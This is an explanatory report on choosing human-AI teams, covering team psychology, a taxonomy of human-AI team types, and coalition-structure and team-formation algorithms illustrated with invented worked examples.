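# Choosing human-AI teams by algorithm, and where the psychology of human teams stops applying

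## What is a human-AI team, and what does forming one involve?

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system that work towards a common goal and depend on each other's work to reach it. Forming such a team means choosing its members. For example, a manager might have four analysts, three AI agents and two projects to finish. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, such as searching files, writing code or sending messages, without a person directing each one. The manager could give every agent to one project, split them between the projects, or leave one idle because the analysts spend more time checking its output than it saves them. Four analysts and three agents can form 105 different teams with at least one of each, and the manager has seen very few of them at work.

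Computer scientists have algorithms for choices like this one, and organisational psychologists have models of what makes a team perform well. But those models describe teams of people, and three of the manager's seven candidates are software.

Companies already sell AI agents meant to join teams. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, list Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as examples. They studied a similar agent that a large technology company placed in more than 20 of its own teams over five months. The agent had its own account, read the team's chat and shared documents, filed bug reports and scheduled meetings, often without waiting for a request. The 17 users the researchers interviewed disagreed about what it was. One said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Another user's team had given the agent a name and female pronouns.

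### Agents, teams and interdependence

In computer science, "agent" covers more than software. Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The composition and formation of effective teams*, count people, robots, programs and even animals as agents if they observe their surroundings and interact with others to get a task done. Below, "AI agent" always means a software agent.

Organisational psychologists have a fairly settled definition of "team". Mathieu et al. (2008) adopt one in which the members of a work team perform tasks that matter to an organisation, share one or more goals, interact socially and depend on each other for their tasks. The team also maintains a boundary with outsiders, and the organisation limits what the team can do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives a shorter definition that keeps the shared goal and interdependence, and adds that each member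 has its own role and responsibilities.

Dependence appears in both versions. Interdependence is the degree to which one member's results hinge on what the others do, and researchers usually distinguish four kinds:

- Pooled: members contribute separately, as when four analysts each write one chapter.
- Sequential: one member must finish before the next can start, as when an AI agent drafts a forecast and an analyst then approves it.
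- Reciprocal: two members pass the work back and forth.
- Intensive: the whole team works on the task at once, like a flight crew in an emergency.

The need for coordination increases from the top of that list to the bottom, according to *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, a study of human-robot teamwork. It also distinguishes required dependence from opportunistic dependence. For example, an analyst who cannot open a database without the agent has to rely on it, while one who could do the search alone, but more slowly, can choose whether to use the agent.

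### When is an AI system a member and not a tool?

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from aviation to distinguish a tool from a teammate. A pilot trusts an autopilot with her life but still treats it as one of the plane's controls, because it does a fixed job that she can easily check. The same pilot would probably be reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of her wingman, because she would have to rely on the drone to decide for itself when she needs help.

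From this, Lyons and colleagues derive five requirements for a human-machine team. The machine must have agency, which they define as the capability and authority to act when and how it desires. It must communicate, and its messages must let people understand its intent. People and machines must share mental models, meaning a common picture of the task, the division of labour and each other's strengths. They must also depend on each other. Other researchers require less. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, reports from a review of 76 studies that a team needs interdependent work towards a common goal and an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the closest form of collaboration, combined with social bonding.

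For the purpose of choosing teams, it is enough to count an AI system as a member if it acts on the team's shared work and other members depend on its actions. An agent that files the bug reports engineers use to plan their week is a member by this definition, but a spell-checker is not. The definition doesn't require shared mental models or social bonds, because whether an AI member needs them should be decided by evidence.

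Many researchers object to calling any machine a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as an extension of its user. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, takes Engelbart's side and prefers the word "supertool". Shneiderman (2021) rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human creativity and responsibility, and describes the common image of a human and a robot shaking hands as archaic.

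Some of the objections concern ability. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) responds that a working dog and its handler make a good team although the dog does not think like a person. Objections of this sort also weaken as machines improve, and the machines of 2007 could do far less than today's.

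Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaborators are parties of similar status. A machine may choose its means, but a person always chooses its ends, however capable the machine becomes. In a workplace that person will usually be the employer, whose interests may differ from those of the worker who works with the machine. The National Academies committee would reply that "teammate" implies neither equal rank nor a loss of human control, but that reply only defends the use of the word and does not address whose interests the machine serves.

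Workers also disagree over whether an AI should show warmth, take initiative or own the outcome of its work, according to a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees by Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026). In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, they report that 732 employees rated a list of qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated the same list for an AI. Choudhuri and colleagues use "co-worker" for both but say the two are not equivalent, since a person can answer for a failure and repair a damaged relationship. Bruni et al., who build such systems, find the debate sterile and propose the term "sidekick".

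The manager can still list AI agents as candidates. But there is reason for caution about what comes next, because theories of human teams assume that members have their own interests and can be held accountable.

### Five types of human-AI team

The experimental literature uses "human-AI team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 with the phrase in their title or keywords. They kept 53 papers, covering 54 studies, that reported experiments involving an AI. They coded each study on four characteristics taken from the psychology of teams: the kind of interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who led, and how information flowed. Studies with the same combination of characteristics make up a type, and five types had at least three studies each.

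| Type | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | Sequential | Fixed | One leader | 18 | The AI suggests a label for an image and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Fixed | Shared | 11 | An AI navigator, a pilot and a photographer fly a simulated reconnaissance mission |
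| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Fixed | One leader | 6 | Person and AI split the kitchen jobs in the video game *Overcooked* |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 | Person and AI both try to score in the car-football game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

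An AI assistant team and a paired equanimity team each consist of one person and one AI, but they differ on all four characteristics. An experiment with *Rocket League* might show how two players should hand the lead to each other, but that finding would not apply to image labelling, where the person always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli conclude that researchers should not treat results from different types as interchangeable, and they warn that reviews which pool all the studies are likely to lose these differences. They base their argument on how the teams are built and did not compare experimental results, so it is still unclear how poorly findings from one type apply to another.

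If a human-AI team must include an AI that people see as a teammate and that has a unique role, 25 of the 54 studies (46%) don't qualify. These are all 18 AI assistant studies, because the AI there is hard to tell from a tool, and the seven studies in which the person and the AI do the same job.

Most of the studies in the review paired one person with one AI, and the larger teams had either several people and one AI or one person and several AIs. The review therefore contains no experiment on a team with two or more of each. This is its most awkward finding for a manager with four analysts and three agents, who would often want to build such a team. Hughes and Habli's search would have missed papers that use the terms "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teams, so such experiments may exist elsewhere.

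### Two disciplines and one phrase

Computer scientists mostly use "team formation" to mean deciding which agents will be in a team, while psychologists use it for what happens afterwards, when the members learn to work together and settle their roles. Andrejczuk and colleagues follow the psychologists and call the choosing "team composition". In this report, team formation means choosing which candidates will make up a team, and team composition means the mix of attributes, such as skill and personality, that the members bring to it.

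In most of the algorithms that Andrejczuk and colleagues reviewed, a candidate either has a skill or lacks it, and skills are fixed and known in advance. These algorithms assume that a team will succeed if its members' skills together cover what the task requires. They then search for the team with the lowest cost, the greatest total benefit or the best expected result.

Psychologists would accept little of this, because people learn and forget, and they work harder for some rewards and in some organisations than in others. Psychologists also judge a team partly by how the work affects its members, including their satisfaction and stress, while computer scientists tend to measure time, cost or correct answers. Yet psychologists have mostly produced rules of thumb for managers who put teams together by hand. Andrejczuk and colleagues point out that psychology lacks a worked-out mapping from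 people's abilities to types of task, which an algorithm needs as input.

### The value function

A number for each possible team would let an algorithm use psychology's findings. A value function is a rule that assigns this number. For any group S of candidates from the pool, v(S) is how well that group is expected to do on a given task.

Suppose the manager counts finished reports per week. Ana, an analyst, produces 10 alone, so v({Ana}) = 10. An AI agent produces 14 alone, so v({agent}) = 14. Together they might produce 20, which is more than either produces alone but less than the sum of their scores, 24. With a different analyst, who rechecks everything the agent writes, the pair might produce 12, fewer than the agent alone. Adding individual scores works for purely pooled work, where nobody's output affects anyone else's. Hughes and Habli found no experiment on a human-AI team doing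 purely pooled work.

Qadri and colleagues describe a case in which a sum of skill scores would have been misleading. Their agent could read a shared folder and spot contradictions between documents, a potentially useful skill. But it did not account for teams keeping old drafts, and it left many comments on them, each of which sent a developer a notification. One user said that it "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent would have scored high on finding discrepancies, but its effect on the team that day was negative.

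Nobody can fill in v(S) by trying every team. Seven candidates make 127 possible teams, counting teams of one, and thirty make more than a billion. The manager has to estimate the value of untried teams from what is known about their members, and for people that knowledge comes from psychology. The same person and AI can also form different types of team from the table, working as leader and assistant or as equals, so a value for the pair means little until someone specifies which type.

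### Inputs, processes and emergent states

Psychologists have most often described teams with the input-process-output model. Inputs are what a team starts with, such as its members' skills, its resources and its constraints. Processes are how the members coordinate, cooperate and communicate. Outputs are the results. Lyons and colleagues stress that processes turn inputs into outputs, so two teams with equally skilled members can get very different results.

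Teams also develop emergent states, which are conditions that arise as a team works and then affect its results. Examples include trust between members, cohesion and the team's confidence in itself. A manager can't select for these states directly because candidates don't bring them to the team. Results also affect emergent states. A cohesive team tends to perform better, and good performance makes it more cohesive. Mathieu et al. (2019) describe teams as dynamic systems in which composition, structure and the mechanisms that link them to results develop together.

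Whoever forms a team controls only some of the inputs. A value function must therefore estimate the result directly from the members' attributes, using assumptions about the processes and emergent states in between. For example, some algorithms favour candidates who have worked together before, on the assumption that they will need less communication. That is a sensible guess for two analysts, but for an analyst and an AI agent it depends, among other things, on whether the agent has kept any memory of the earlier project.

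Researchers have begun to apply models of human teams to mixed teams. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* sorts findings on mixed teams under the headings of the 2019 model by Mathieu et al., which was developed for teams of people. Sorting findings under a heading such as trust does not establish that trust has the same causes and effects when one party is a machine. The National Academies committee found it unclear whether models of human teams, or of teams of people and animals, suited human-AI teams at all, and listed this among the gaps in the research. Anyone who wants an algorithm to choose such teams needs to know which parts of a value function built for people remain true when a member is an AI system.

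## How can an algorithm divide a pool of members into teams?

There are 877 ways to divide the manager's four analysts and three agents into teams. Computer scientists call the search for the best division coalition structure generation. A coalition is a team, and a coalition structure is a division of the whole pool that puts each candidate in exactly one team. They apply it to problems such as grouping delivery companies that could share deliveries, or organising rescue workers after a disaster.

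The input is the value v(S) of every possible team S. The value V of a division into k teams is the sum of the values of those teams:

V = v(S₁) + v(S₂) + … + v(Sₖ)

The algorithm must return the division with the largest V. It also determines how many teams there are, and a team can have a single member. An agent the manager leaves idle counts as a team of one with a value of zero. Choosing one team for one task, without assigning everyone else to a team, is a separate problem.

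Adding up the teams' values assumes that a gain in one team makes up for an equal loss in another, so the division with the highest total may still contain a team that does badly.

### When merging teams helps

If merging two teams never lowers their combined value, the best division is one team containing everyone. In symbols, the condition is v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two teams S and T with no member in common, where S ∪ T is the merged team. If merging always lowers the combined value, everyone should work alone. Neither case requires a search, and *GRASP and Path-Relinking for Coalition Structure Generation* (Di Mauro, Basile and colleagues, 2011) sets both aside as trivial.

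Game theorists used to argue that merging two teams does no harm in nearly every situation, because the members could always carry on as they had before. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, by Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. Coordination takes time and messages. A larger team also has a harder planning problem, and if time is short it may plan less well than two small teams would have. Most workplaces probably have some candidates who are better together and some who are better apart, and then the algorithm has to search the possible divisions.

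The number of ways to divide a pool into teams grows very quickly with the size of the pool. Four candidates can be divided in 15 ways and 20 candidates in 51,724,158,235,372, as Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2009) note in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. A computer that checked a million divisions a second would need about 600 days to check them all for 20 candidates. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the pool grows.

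### An example with two people and two agents

The numbers in this example are invented. A and B are people, and M and N are AI agents running on the same model. Alone, A is worth 4, B is worth 3, and M and N are worth 5 each. A and B together are worth 8, A with either agent is worth 10, and B with either agent is worth 9, so each of these pairs is worth 1 more than the sum of its members' separate values. M and N together are worth only 6, because they mostly repeat each other's work. The teams ABM, ABN and AMN are worth 12 each, BMN is worth 11, and all four together are worth 17.

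Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving smaller ones first and storing the answers. Here, for each group S of candidates, it computes f(S), the most the group can be worth if it may either stay together or split up.

1. **Single members.** Nobody can split a team of one, so f equals v.
2. **Pairs.** The algorithm compares each pair's value with the sum of its members' values. A and B stay together, since 8 is more than 4 + 3, and so does every pair of a person and an agent. M and N split, since 5 + 5 is more than 6, and the algorithm stores f(MN) = 10.
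3. **Groups of three.** For A, M and N, staying together gives 12. Setting A apart gives 4 + f(MN) = 14. Setting M apart gives 5 + f(AN) = 15, and setting N apart gives the same. So f(AMN) = 15.
4. **The whole pool.** There are seven ways to cut four candidates into two groups. The algorithm looks up f for both groups each time, and compares the seven sums with 17, the value of keeping everyone together.

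| Group | Value as one team | Best cut into two | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 8 | A and B: 7 | 8 |
| AM or AN | 10 | Person and agent apart: 9 | 10 |
| BM or BN | 9 | Person and agent apart: 8 | 9 |
| MN | 6 | M and N: 10 | 10 |
| ABM or ABN | 12 | Any member apart: 13 | 13 |
| AMN | 12 | One agent apart: 15 | 15 |
| BMN | 11 | One agent apart: 14 | 14 |
| ABMN | 17 | AM and BN, or AN and BM: 19 | 19 |

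The best division pairs each person with one agent and is worth 19. Either person can work with either agent, because M and N are copies. If the manager kept the two people together, the best total would be 18, with each agent working alone.

### What an exact answer costs

With four candidates the algorithm checks 25 cuts, which is more work than listing the 15 divisions. In larger pools it takes less work than listing every division, because it reuses each stored answer many times. In any cut, each candidate is in the first part, in the second part, or outside the group being cut, so the number of cuts grows in proportion to 3ⁿ for n candidates. The exact count is (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2.

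| Candidates | Possible teams | Divisions | Cuts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 7 | 127 | 877 | 966 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 | 7,141,686 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 | 1,742,343,625 |

Either method would finish at once for the manager's seven candidates. Larger pools soon become a problem even for dynamic programming. In *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024) timed an improved version, which took 3.7 seconds for 20 candidates and almost two hours for 27. If the time kept tripling with each extra candidate, 40 would take more than 300 years. The method also has to store an entry for every possible team, and it gives no usable answer until it finishes.

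### Stopping early with a guarantee

A manager may need an answer before the search is over. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return the best division it has found so far. Sandholm and colleagues asked how much of the search such an algorithm must complete before it can guarantee anything about the quality of that division.

Their method first checks the whole pool as one team, then every division into exactly two teams. For a pool of n members, that makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, which together include every possible team. If no team has a negative value and the most valuable team is worth x, at least one division checked is worth x or more. The best possible division has at most n teams, each worth at most x, so it is worth at most n times the best division checked. No algorithm can guarantee any such limit by checking fewer divisions, because a team it has not checked might be worth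 more than all the others put together.

In the example with A, B, M and N, this first stage checks eight divisions, including the best one, which is worth 19. At that point, the algorithm can guarantee only that no division is worth more than 4 × 19 = 76. Checking one more division, in which everyone works alone, halves that limit to 38. Even then, the algorithm can't prove that the division worth 19 is the best.

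The guarantee improves slowly as the algorithm searches more divisions. Rahwan and colleagues calculated that with 24 candidates, the algorithm can guarantee only 8.3% of the best possible value after searching 8.4 million divisions. It must search more than 22 trillion to guarantee 25%, and all of them to guarantee more than 50%. These are worst cases, and the best division found so far may be much better than the guarantee, but a manager would have no way of knowing whether it is.

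### Ruling out divisions by team size

Rahwan and colleagues got much better guarantees by grouping the possible divisions by team size. For example, four candidates can form one team of four, a team of three and a single, two pairs, a pair and two singles, or four singles. With 24 candidates, there are only 1,575 such patterns, compared with about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ divisions.

The algorithm reads through the team values once and records the highest and the average value for each team size. Adding the highest values for the team sizes in a pattern gives an upper bound, which no division with that pattern can exceed. Adding the averages instead gives the average value of the pattern's divisions, so the best division must be worth at least that much. In the example, the highest values for teams of one, two, three and four are 5, 10, 12 and 17.

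| Team sizes | Divisions | Average value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 17.2 | 20 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Some division into two pairs must be worth at least 17.3. No division in the first two rows can be worth more than 17, so the algorithm discards all five without evaluating any. It then searches the divisions into two pairs and finds one worth 19. The upper bound of 20 was slightly too high because it counted A twice, once with M and once with N.

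Two patterns could still beat 19, so the algorithm searches them too. It uses a technique called branch and bound, which abandons a partway-built division once it can no longer beat 19. For example, a division that starts with A and B as its pair has 8 so far. Two singles can add at most 5 each, which makes 18, so the algorithm drops that division.

With 27 candidates, this search found the best division in 0.175% of the time that improved dynamic programming needed. After reading the values, and before searching any pattern in full, it could usually guarantee a division worth at least 40% of the best possible value. But if the upper bounds are all close together, the algorithm can discard very little and may check almost every division, which is far slower than dynamic programming. The fastest exact methods therefore combine this search with dynamic programming.

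### Faster methods since 2024

One of these combinations is SMART, a 2024 method by Taguelmimt and colleagues. It takes advantage of the fact that dynamic programming doesn't have to work through groups of every size. In the four-member example, the algorithm could skip the groups of three because it can reach every division by cutting the whole pool and then cutting pairs. That leaves 13 cuts instead of 25, and the answer is still 19. For ten candidates, SMART runs one process on groups of two, four, six and ten and another on groups of two, eight and ten, which together cover every division. Other processes search by team size at the same time, and when any process finds a good division, it helps the rest discard bad ones.

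SMART was faster than the two leading earlier methods, ODP-IP and BOSS, in every test. Its dynamic programming part took 57 minutes for 27 candidates, about half as long as the older version. But its worst-case time still grows in proportion to 3ⁿ for n candidates, so adding one candidate triples that time, which more than cancels the gain from halving it.

The same is true of SEFAR, the newest exact method, which Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026) present in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*. It chooses in advance which group sizes to process, only once for each pool size. SEFAR took 7.9 seconds at worst with 22 candidates, while improved dynamic programming took 24.7. It was faster than ODP-IP and BOSS on some kinds of input and about as fast on others, but ODP-IP was faster on one. The paper does not compare SEFAR with SMART, so it is unclear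 which is faster.

With hundreds of candidates, researchers give up the guarantee of finding the best division. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, which starts from one division and improves it by splitting and merging teams. Whenever it finds a new best division, it also tries the divisions that lie between the old best and the new one. Several such searches run at once from different starting points. In pools small enough to check with an exact method, SALDAE found the best division in 91% of cases on one kind of input, while two rival methods found it in 7% and 5%. SALDAE can handle thousands of candidates, but nobody can calculate the best division at that size, so the tests show only that it usually finds better divisions than its rivals.

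Another way to save time is to assume something about teams' values. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (Majumdar, 2025) presents a theorem that, under one such assumption, a simple greedy method quickly gets close to the best division. In this model, certain groups of members each earn a bonus for any team that contains the whole group, and the rest of a team's value is random noise. A merged team keeps every bonus its parts had, so putting the whole pool in one team collects all the bonuses. Apart from the noise, this is the trivial case in which merging never lowers the total value. The theorem does not help with a pool like A, B, M and N, where two of the members are better apart.

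Nearly all the speeds above come from tests on randomly generated team values, and the method of generating them can affect the results. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that if every team's value is a random number between 0 and 1, whatever its size, a division into k teams is worth k/2 on average, so divisions into many tiny teams tend to score highest. Rahwan and colleagues found the standard test distributions biased and proposed a new one. Real teams may produce easier or harder inputs than any of these.

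### When one team's value depends on the others

A team's value often depends on how the rest of the pool is divided, although we have treated v(S) as independent of this so far. For example, two teams may compete for the same reviewers, or one team may finish work that another needed done anyway. An externality is the change in one team's value when two other teams merge.

Suppose M and N in the four-member example share a limited allowance of computing time, and agents use more of it when they work with a person. If both agents are paired with people, each pair is then worth 1 less. The division that was worth 19 is now worth 9 + 8 = 17. A better choice is to pair one person with one agent and let the other two work alone, which is still worth 18. A list of 15 team values can't capture this, because the value of A and M together now depends on whether B and N are also working together.

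Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues developed the first algorithm for such cases in *Anytime coalition structure generation in multi-agent systems with positive or negative externalities* (2012). The main difficulty is the size of the input. The algorithm needs a separate value for each team in each division where that team appears, which means more than 4 × 10¹⁴ values for 20 candidates. If externalities can take any form, the only way to be sure of finding the best division is to examine every division, since the last one examined might be the best.

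The algorithm therefore requires that merging teams either never harms other teams or never benefits them. Either condition is enough to calculate upper and lower bounds and discard some divisions. Shared resources and conflicting goals usually produce harm, and overlapping goals usually produce benefits. A workplace could easily have both, for example if two teams share a computing budget and reuse each other's code. In that case, neither condition holds.

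### Where the values come from

Every exact method described here starts from a complete list of team values. Without externalities, the list for n candidates has up to 2ⁿ − 1 values. The manager's seven candidates can form 127 teams, and trying out each one for a week would take almost two and a half years. By then the company would probably have replaced the agents' underlying model, and many of the early results would no longer apply.

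Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, describe a way to divide the calculation among the agents. Each agent works out which teams it should evaluate, without exchanging any messages. No two agents evaluate the same team, and each evaluates only teams that it would belong to. Payne and Riley restrict agents to their own teams because an agent has no stake in a team it will never join, and might even gain by misreporting its value. An agent could still misreport the value of its own teams. The method also assumes that an agent can calculate a team's value, and no one has a formula for the value of a team of two analysts and an AI agent.

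Some models require fewer values. In *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2012) study members, human or automated, who are linked in a network. In their simplest model, each link has a positive or negative weight, and a team is worth the sum of the weights between its members. Twenty candidates then require at most 190 weights instead of 1,048,575 team values. If the network is close to a tree, with few loops, the time to find the best division grows only in proportion to the number of members. For general networks, the problem remains NP-complete.

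This shortcut leaves out effects that arise only among three or more members. In the four-member example, the individual scores of A, B and M add up to 12, and each of the three pairs among them adds 1, so the shortcut would give a value of 15 for the team ABM. The team's value in the example is 12, which could happen if adding a third member led to extra meetings.

None of these algorithms can detect a wrong value. Suppose the manager did not realise that M and N repeat each other's work, and entered 12 for the pair instead of 6. Dynamic programming would then put the two people in one team and the two agents in another, for a total of 20. The true total would be 14, the second-lowest of the 15 divisions.

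## How can an algorithm choose one team for one task?

A manager who needs one team to produce a single report can leave most of the pool unassigned. *Optimizing Team Staffing* (Boyce-Jacino and Harrington, 2022) distinguishes this decision from forming several teams at once and from replacing one member of an existing team. The paper is a review for the US Army, where first sergeants make the final placement of new soldiers and often rely on rules of thumb and intuition.

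*Finding a Team of Experts in Social Networks* (Lappas, Liu and Terzi, 2009) defines the choice as a problem that later algorithms extend. The input is a list of the skills the task requires, each candidate's skills, and a network that links the candidates. Each link has a communication cost, which measures how hard it is for the two candidates it connects to work together. The algorithm must find the team with the lowest communication cost whose members together have every required skill.

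This method needs far less input than a list of every team's value. For seven candidates, the manager fills in seven skill lists and at most 21 costs, instead of 127 team values. In effect, a team that lacks a required skill has no value, and the lower the cost of any other team, the higher its value.

### Diameter and spanning tree

Lappas and colleagues offer two ways to combine the weights of separate links into one score for a team, where lower is better. The distance between two members is the total weight of the links on the route with the lowest total weight between them, which may pass through other members.

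- The diameter is the largest distance between any two members.
- The spanning tree cost is the total cost of the cheapest set of links that connects everyone.

Suppose a task needs law, statistics and writing, and the manager can choose from three analysts and an AI agent, M. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Skills | Cost with Ana | Cost with Ben | Cost with Cai | Cost with M |
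|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Law | – | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | Statistics | 4 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Cai | Statistics, writing | 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| M | Statistics, writing | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

If all four worked together, the diameter would be 2, because Ana could reach Ben or Cai through M. The spanning tree's cost would be 3, one for each person's link to M. Without Ben, the diameter would still be 2, but the tree's cost would fall to 2. Leaving out a spare member may therefore not help an algorithm minimise the diameter, but it usually helps minimise the tree cost.

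### The RarestFirst algorithm

Finding the cheapest team is NP-complete under either cost. Lappas and colleagues therefore use faster methods that find a good team, though not always the best. Their method for the diameter is RarestFirst:

1. For each required skill, list the candidates who have it. Only Ana has law, Cai and M have writing, and Ben, Cai and M have statistics.
2. Take the skill with the shortest list, which here is law. Every possible team must include someone from that list.
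3. For each candidate on the list, find the nearest person or agent with each of the other skills, and record the largest of these distances. M is the nearest to Ana for both statistics and writing, at a distance of 1.
4. Choose the candidate whose recorded distance is smallest, and add the nearest holders of the other skills. Anyone on the cheapest routes to them also joins, as a go-between.

The algorithm picks Ana and M, with a diameter of 1. But suppose people have to check M's work, which increases the length of each of its links to 4. Cai is now the nearest to Ana for both missing skills, at a distance of 3, so the algorithm picks Ana and Cai. The choice changes once M's links are longer than 3.

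RarestFirst can also add people the team doesn't need. If the cost between Ana and Ben were 2 instead of 4, Ben would be the nearest statistician, so the algorithm would pick Ben for statistics and Cai for writing, although Cai can do both. The diameter would still be 3. In Lappas and colleagues' tests, RarestFirst tended to produce relatively large teams, especially for tasks requiring many skills.

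RarestFirst chooses a team whose diameter is at most twice the smallest possible. The team with the smallest diameter must include someone with the rarest skill, and everyone else in it is within one diameter of that person. RarestFirst chooses the candidate with the rarest skill whose specialists in the other skills are closest, so those specialists are also within that smallest diameter of the candidate. Any two of them are therefore at most twice that distance apart.

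To keep the spanning tree cost low, Lappas and colleagues add an artificial point to the network for each required skill and link it to every candidate who has that skill. They then build a tree with a low total edge weight that connects all the skill points. The candidates on the tree become the team.

### What the costs stand for

Lappas and colleagues tested these methods on 5,508 computer scientists. They counted a word as a researcher's skill if it appeared in the titles of at least two of that person's papers, and treated two people as close if they had written a large share of their papers together. For one task, the required skills were the words in the title of Sergey Brin and Larry Page's paper on their web search engine. RarestFirst selected a team of seven that included neither Brin nor Page.

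For several other papers, the proposed team included some of the real authors. Lappas and colleagues take this as support for their approach, but the support is weak because the same papers had helped supply the data on skills and links. None of the proposed teams did any work, so the tests show that the algorithms find closely connected teams but not whether such teams perform better.

A company could estimate the costs between people from its organisation chart or from records of joint projects, but a new AI agent appears in neither. Lappas and colleagues connect separate parts of a network with links of very high cost, which would keep an unconnected agent out of nearly every team. An agent that everyone messages would look close to everybody, as M did at first, even if people spent hours correcting it. Each link also has the same cost in both directions, whereas checking M's work takes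 Ana's time and none of M's.

### Leaving a skill uncovered

Sometimes the last skill costs more than it is worth. Vombatkere, Terzi and Lappas (2025), in *A QUBO Framework for Team Formation*, drop the rule that a team must have every skill, and give each team a score:

score = λ × (number of required skills covered) − cost

The manager sets λ, the value of covering one more skill. A team's score is λ times the number of skills it covers, minus its cost. The cost can be the members' fees or the sum of the communication costs between all pairs, and a third version limits the size of the team. With λ = 2 and M's links at 4, Ana and Cai cover three skills at a cost of 3, so they score 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. Cai alone covers two skills at no cost and scores 4, as does M alone. The best choice therefore has no lawyer, so if the report needs legal approval, the manager has to keep law as a fixed requirement.

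According to *Multi-team Formation System for Collaborative Crowdsourcing* (2025), other researchers have measured each member's distance from a project leader or added a budget. The method in *Forming Coordinated Teams that Balance Task Coverage and Expert Workload* (2025) handles several tasks at once and is designed to cover as many skills as possible while keeping down the busiest person's workload.

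### Graded skills

In the example, Cai and M both have the writing skill, so the algorithm treats them as equally good writers. Andrejczuk and colleagues criticise this approach for assuming that anyone with a skill has enough of it and for ignoring the quality of the work.

Lappas and colleagues suggest giving each candidate a level for each skill and setting a minimum level for the task. Suppose Cai's writing is at level 3, M's is at level 4, and the report needs level 4. Cai no longer counts as a writer, and every team that covers the task must include M. The algorithm stays the same because the minimum turns each level back into a yes or a no, so a writer at level 5 would get no more credit than one at level 4.

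Andrejczuk and colleagues also describe a model in which the chance of success depends on the member's level and the difficulty of the task. Agents learn these chances by working with each other repeatedly. This model is closer to how a manager thinks about staff, but it requires a record of past work.

### Teams that can lose a member

Ana may fall ill, or M's supplier may withdraw it. In *How to Form a Task-Oriented Robust Team*, Okimoto, Schwind and colleagues (2015) call a team k-robust if it can still do everything required after losing any k members. They prove that a team is k-robust exactly when more than k members can do each required part of the work.

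No team in the example is even 1-robust, because only Ana has law. If Ben also had law, the whole pool of four would be 1-robust, but no smaller team would be, because a 1-robust team would need both Ana and Ben for law and both Cai and M for writing.

The problem is NP-complete with or without a robustness requirement, but robust teams cost more. In one of Okimoto and colleagues' examples, the cheapest team for a single job costs 2. A team that can still do the job after losing any one member costs 5, and a team that can lose any two costs 10.

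The test counts two agents that run on the same model as two members, even though one fault could stop both. It also checks only what happens when a member leaves, so if M stays but gets the statistics wrong, the test still counts statistics as covered.

### Learning how well members combine

Two good analysts may work badly together, and a list of their skills won't show it. *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Liemhetcharat and Veloso, 2012) uses past results to estimate how well team members work together. It represents them in a synergy graph, a network in which each member has an ability score and members who work well together are close to each other. The value of a pair is the sum of their abilities, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the distance between them grows. The value of a larger team is the average value of all its pairs.

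For example, suppose Ana's ability is 6, Cai's is 5 and M's is 8. Cai has a direct link to each of the others, but Ana and M are two links apart. If the weight is 1 divided by the number of links, the values are:

- Ana and Cai: 1 × (6 + 5) = 11
- Cai and M: 1 × (5 + 8) = 13
- Ana and M: ½ × (6 + 8) = 7
- All three: (11 + 13 + 7) / 3 = 10.3

Ana does better with Cai than with M, although M has the higher ability. A task with several parts can have a separate ability score for each part. But the formula averages over pairs, so it gives no value for a team of one, and a manager could not use it to decide whether M needs a partner.

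The learning algorithm starts with a random network and the recorded results of small teams. It works out which abilities would best explain the results if that network were correct. It then adds or removes a link at random and estimates the abilities again. It usually keeps the change if the new network makes the recorded results more likely. It occasionally keeps a change that makes them less likely, which helps it avoid stopping at a network that no single change would improve.

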